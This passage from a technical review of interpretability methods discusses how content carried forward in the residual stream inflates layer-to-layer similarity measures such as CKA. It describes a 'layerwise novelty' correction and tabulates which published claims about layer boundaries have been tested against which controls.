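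A stronger test would use the models in which the massive activations were blocked. If the rise in generation performance and the peak in embedding performance stay at the same layers after the valley disappears, the valley does not determine their position. If both move, the connection is much more convincing, as long as the altered model still works well enough to give meaningful scores.

### What each layer inherits from the one before

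All five controls leave in place one shared cause of agreement, which is that each layer's state is the previous layer's state plus an update. Neighbouring layers therefore share content even after every outlier is removed.

Suppose the token embeddings have variance 1 in every direction, and each layer adds an unrelated update of the same size. After k layers the variance is k + 1. With enough tokens, the linear CKA between layers j and k, with j the earlier, is

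CKA = (j + 1)/(k + 1)

Layers 10 and 12 therefore score 11/13, or 0.85, although each layer's update is unrelated to the others. There are no sinks or outlier dimensions to remove. All directions within a layer already have equal variance, so standardization and whitening only rescale each layer, which does not change CKA. Measures based on ranks or neighbours also detect the shared part, because it affects every token.

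Inherited content can also make early boundaries easier to find than late ones. In this example, the drop in CKA from one layer to the next is 1/(k + 2), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.03 after 31 layers. If one layer writes an update with twice the usual variance, the drop rises from 0.25 to 0.40 when the state entering the layer has variance 3, but only from 0.03 to 0.06 when that state has variance 30. The early increase is five times as large, although the update's variance doubled in both cases. In all eight models of Zhang and colleagues, the first CKA peak is between layers 2 and 6, where this effect is strongest.

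Probes and lenses also pick up content carried over from earlier layers. Once a layer has written a word's part of speech into the residual stream, a probe can read it at every later layer until something overwrites or obscures it. Long runs of layers where all the tools show little change may therefore reflect what the stream preserves more than what the layers compute.

### Layerwise novelty

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, propose a way to remove this content. They subtract from each layer whatever a linear map can predict from the previous layer. In symbols, the novelty of layer l is

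nₗ = hₗ − (Bₗhₗ₋₁ + cₗ)

where Bₗ and cₗ give the best linear prediction. In the example of unrelated updates, B is the identity and c is zero, so the novelty is exactly the new update. The CKA between the novelties of any two layers is then zero, apart from chance.

They wanted to explain why translated sentences have similar representations in the middle layers. In their theory, languages share an abstract structure but differ in vocabulary and low-level grammar. A model first computes the language-specific details, then the shared structure, and keeps the earlier results because producing the next word requires them. The middle layers therefore contain both kinds of information. Subtracting the predictable part should remove much of the earlier, language-specific information and make the representations of translations more similar.

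They measured this with information imbalance. For each of N sentences in language A, they find the nearest other sentence j in the same language, then look up its rank r among the neighbours of the translated sentence in language B:

Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) Σ r

A value near zero means that close neighbours in one arrangement remain close in the other, and a value near one means that the two arrangements are unrelated. The value is the average of the two directions.

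The first experiment used eight-layer transformers trained on artificial languages whose grammars shared only their upper levels. Novelty made translations more alike in the early layers and in the middle layer, where the raw states were already most similar. It made them less alike in later layers because it removed high-level information that the residual stream had carried forward. The second experiment tested Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B on English sentences paired with Romanian and Polish translations. Novelty increased the similarity between translations in most layers of both models. It also did better than removing the residual connection or subtracting what individual word embeddings could predict.

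These results suggest that inherited content had partly hidden the similarity between languages. Doshi and colleagues compared languages only within a layer, so the results don't show what would happen to a layer boundary. A researcher could test whether the boundaries remain by computing CKA, probe accuracy and entropy on the novelties.

This control would create its own artifacts. Novelty removes every linear change, so a layer that only rotated all its states would have no novelty, even if the rotation made the states readable by later layers. The late phase of the tuned-lens study could contain this kind of change.

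The regression also needs many tokens. With 4,096 dimensions and at most 4,096 tokens, a linear map can usually fit the next layer perfectly, leaving no residual. With 10,000 independent tokens, fitting the map and measuring the residual on the same data reduces the residual's variance to about 59% of its true value. The map should therefore be fitted on texts separate from those used to measure the residual. Sink tokens have to be removed before fitting, because a single error of 6,000 adds as much to the squared loss as 36 million errors of size 1, so that token would mainly determine the fit.

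### Which claims have faced which controls

The table lists the main claims about similarity and depth, with a column for each of the five controls and a sixth for the removal of inherited content. "Untested" means the study does not report the comparison.

| Claim | Excluding sinks | Removing dimensions or directions | Standardizing | Whitening | Ranks or neighbours | Removing inherited content |
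|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues: abrupt change at layer 4 of Pythia 12B | untested | vanished | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Timkey and van Schijndel: late layers match human word ratings poorly | untested | weakened | weakened | untested | weakened | untested |
| *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*: nearly identical early layers in LLaDA-8B | untested | weakened | untested | untested | untested | untested |
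| The same paper: similarity between depths in Llama-3.1-8B | untested | survived | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues: entropy valley in the middle layers | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Zhang and colleagues: two boundaries in eight models | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Lombardo and colleagues: phases of 20%, 59% and 21% | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
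| Gong and colleagues: workspace bands | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Doshi and colleagues: translations alike in the middle layers | untested | untested | untested | untested | survived | survived |

Only 8 of the 54 entries record a test, and all 8 concern geometry measures. No entry shows a lens or probe boundary both before and after a control. All 24 entries for the four multi-tool studies are untested. The entropy valley counts as untested because blocking the massive activations changed the model itself, whereas the controls in the table leave the model unchanged.

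The three "survived" entries differ in strength. The Llama-3.1-8B result is weak because the study zeroed only one of five similarly large channels. Doshi and colleagues used neighbourhood measures from the start, so their neighbourhood entry reports a finding under a robust measure, without a comparison to CKA on the same states. Their novelty result comes from the most demanding test of the three, because removing inherited content could have eliminated the similarity but increased it in most layers.
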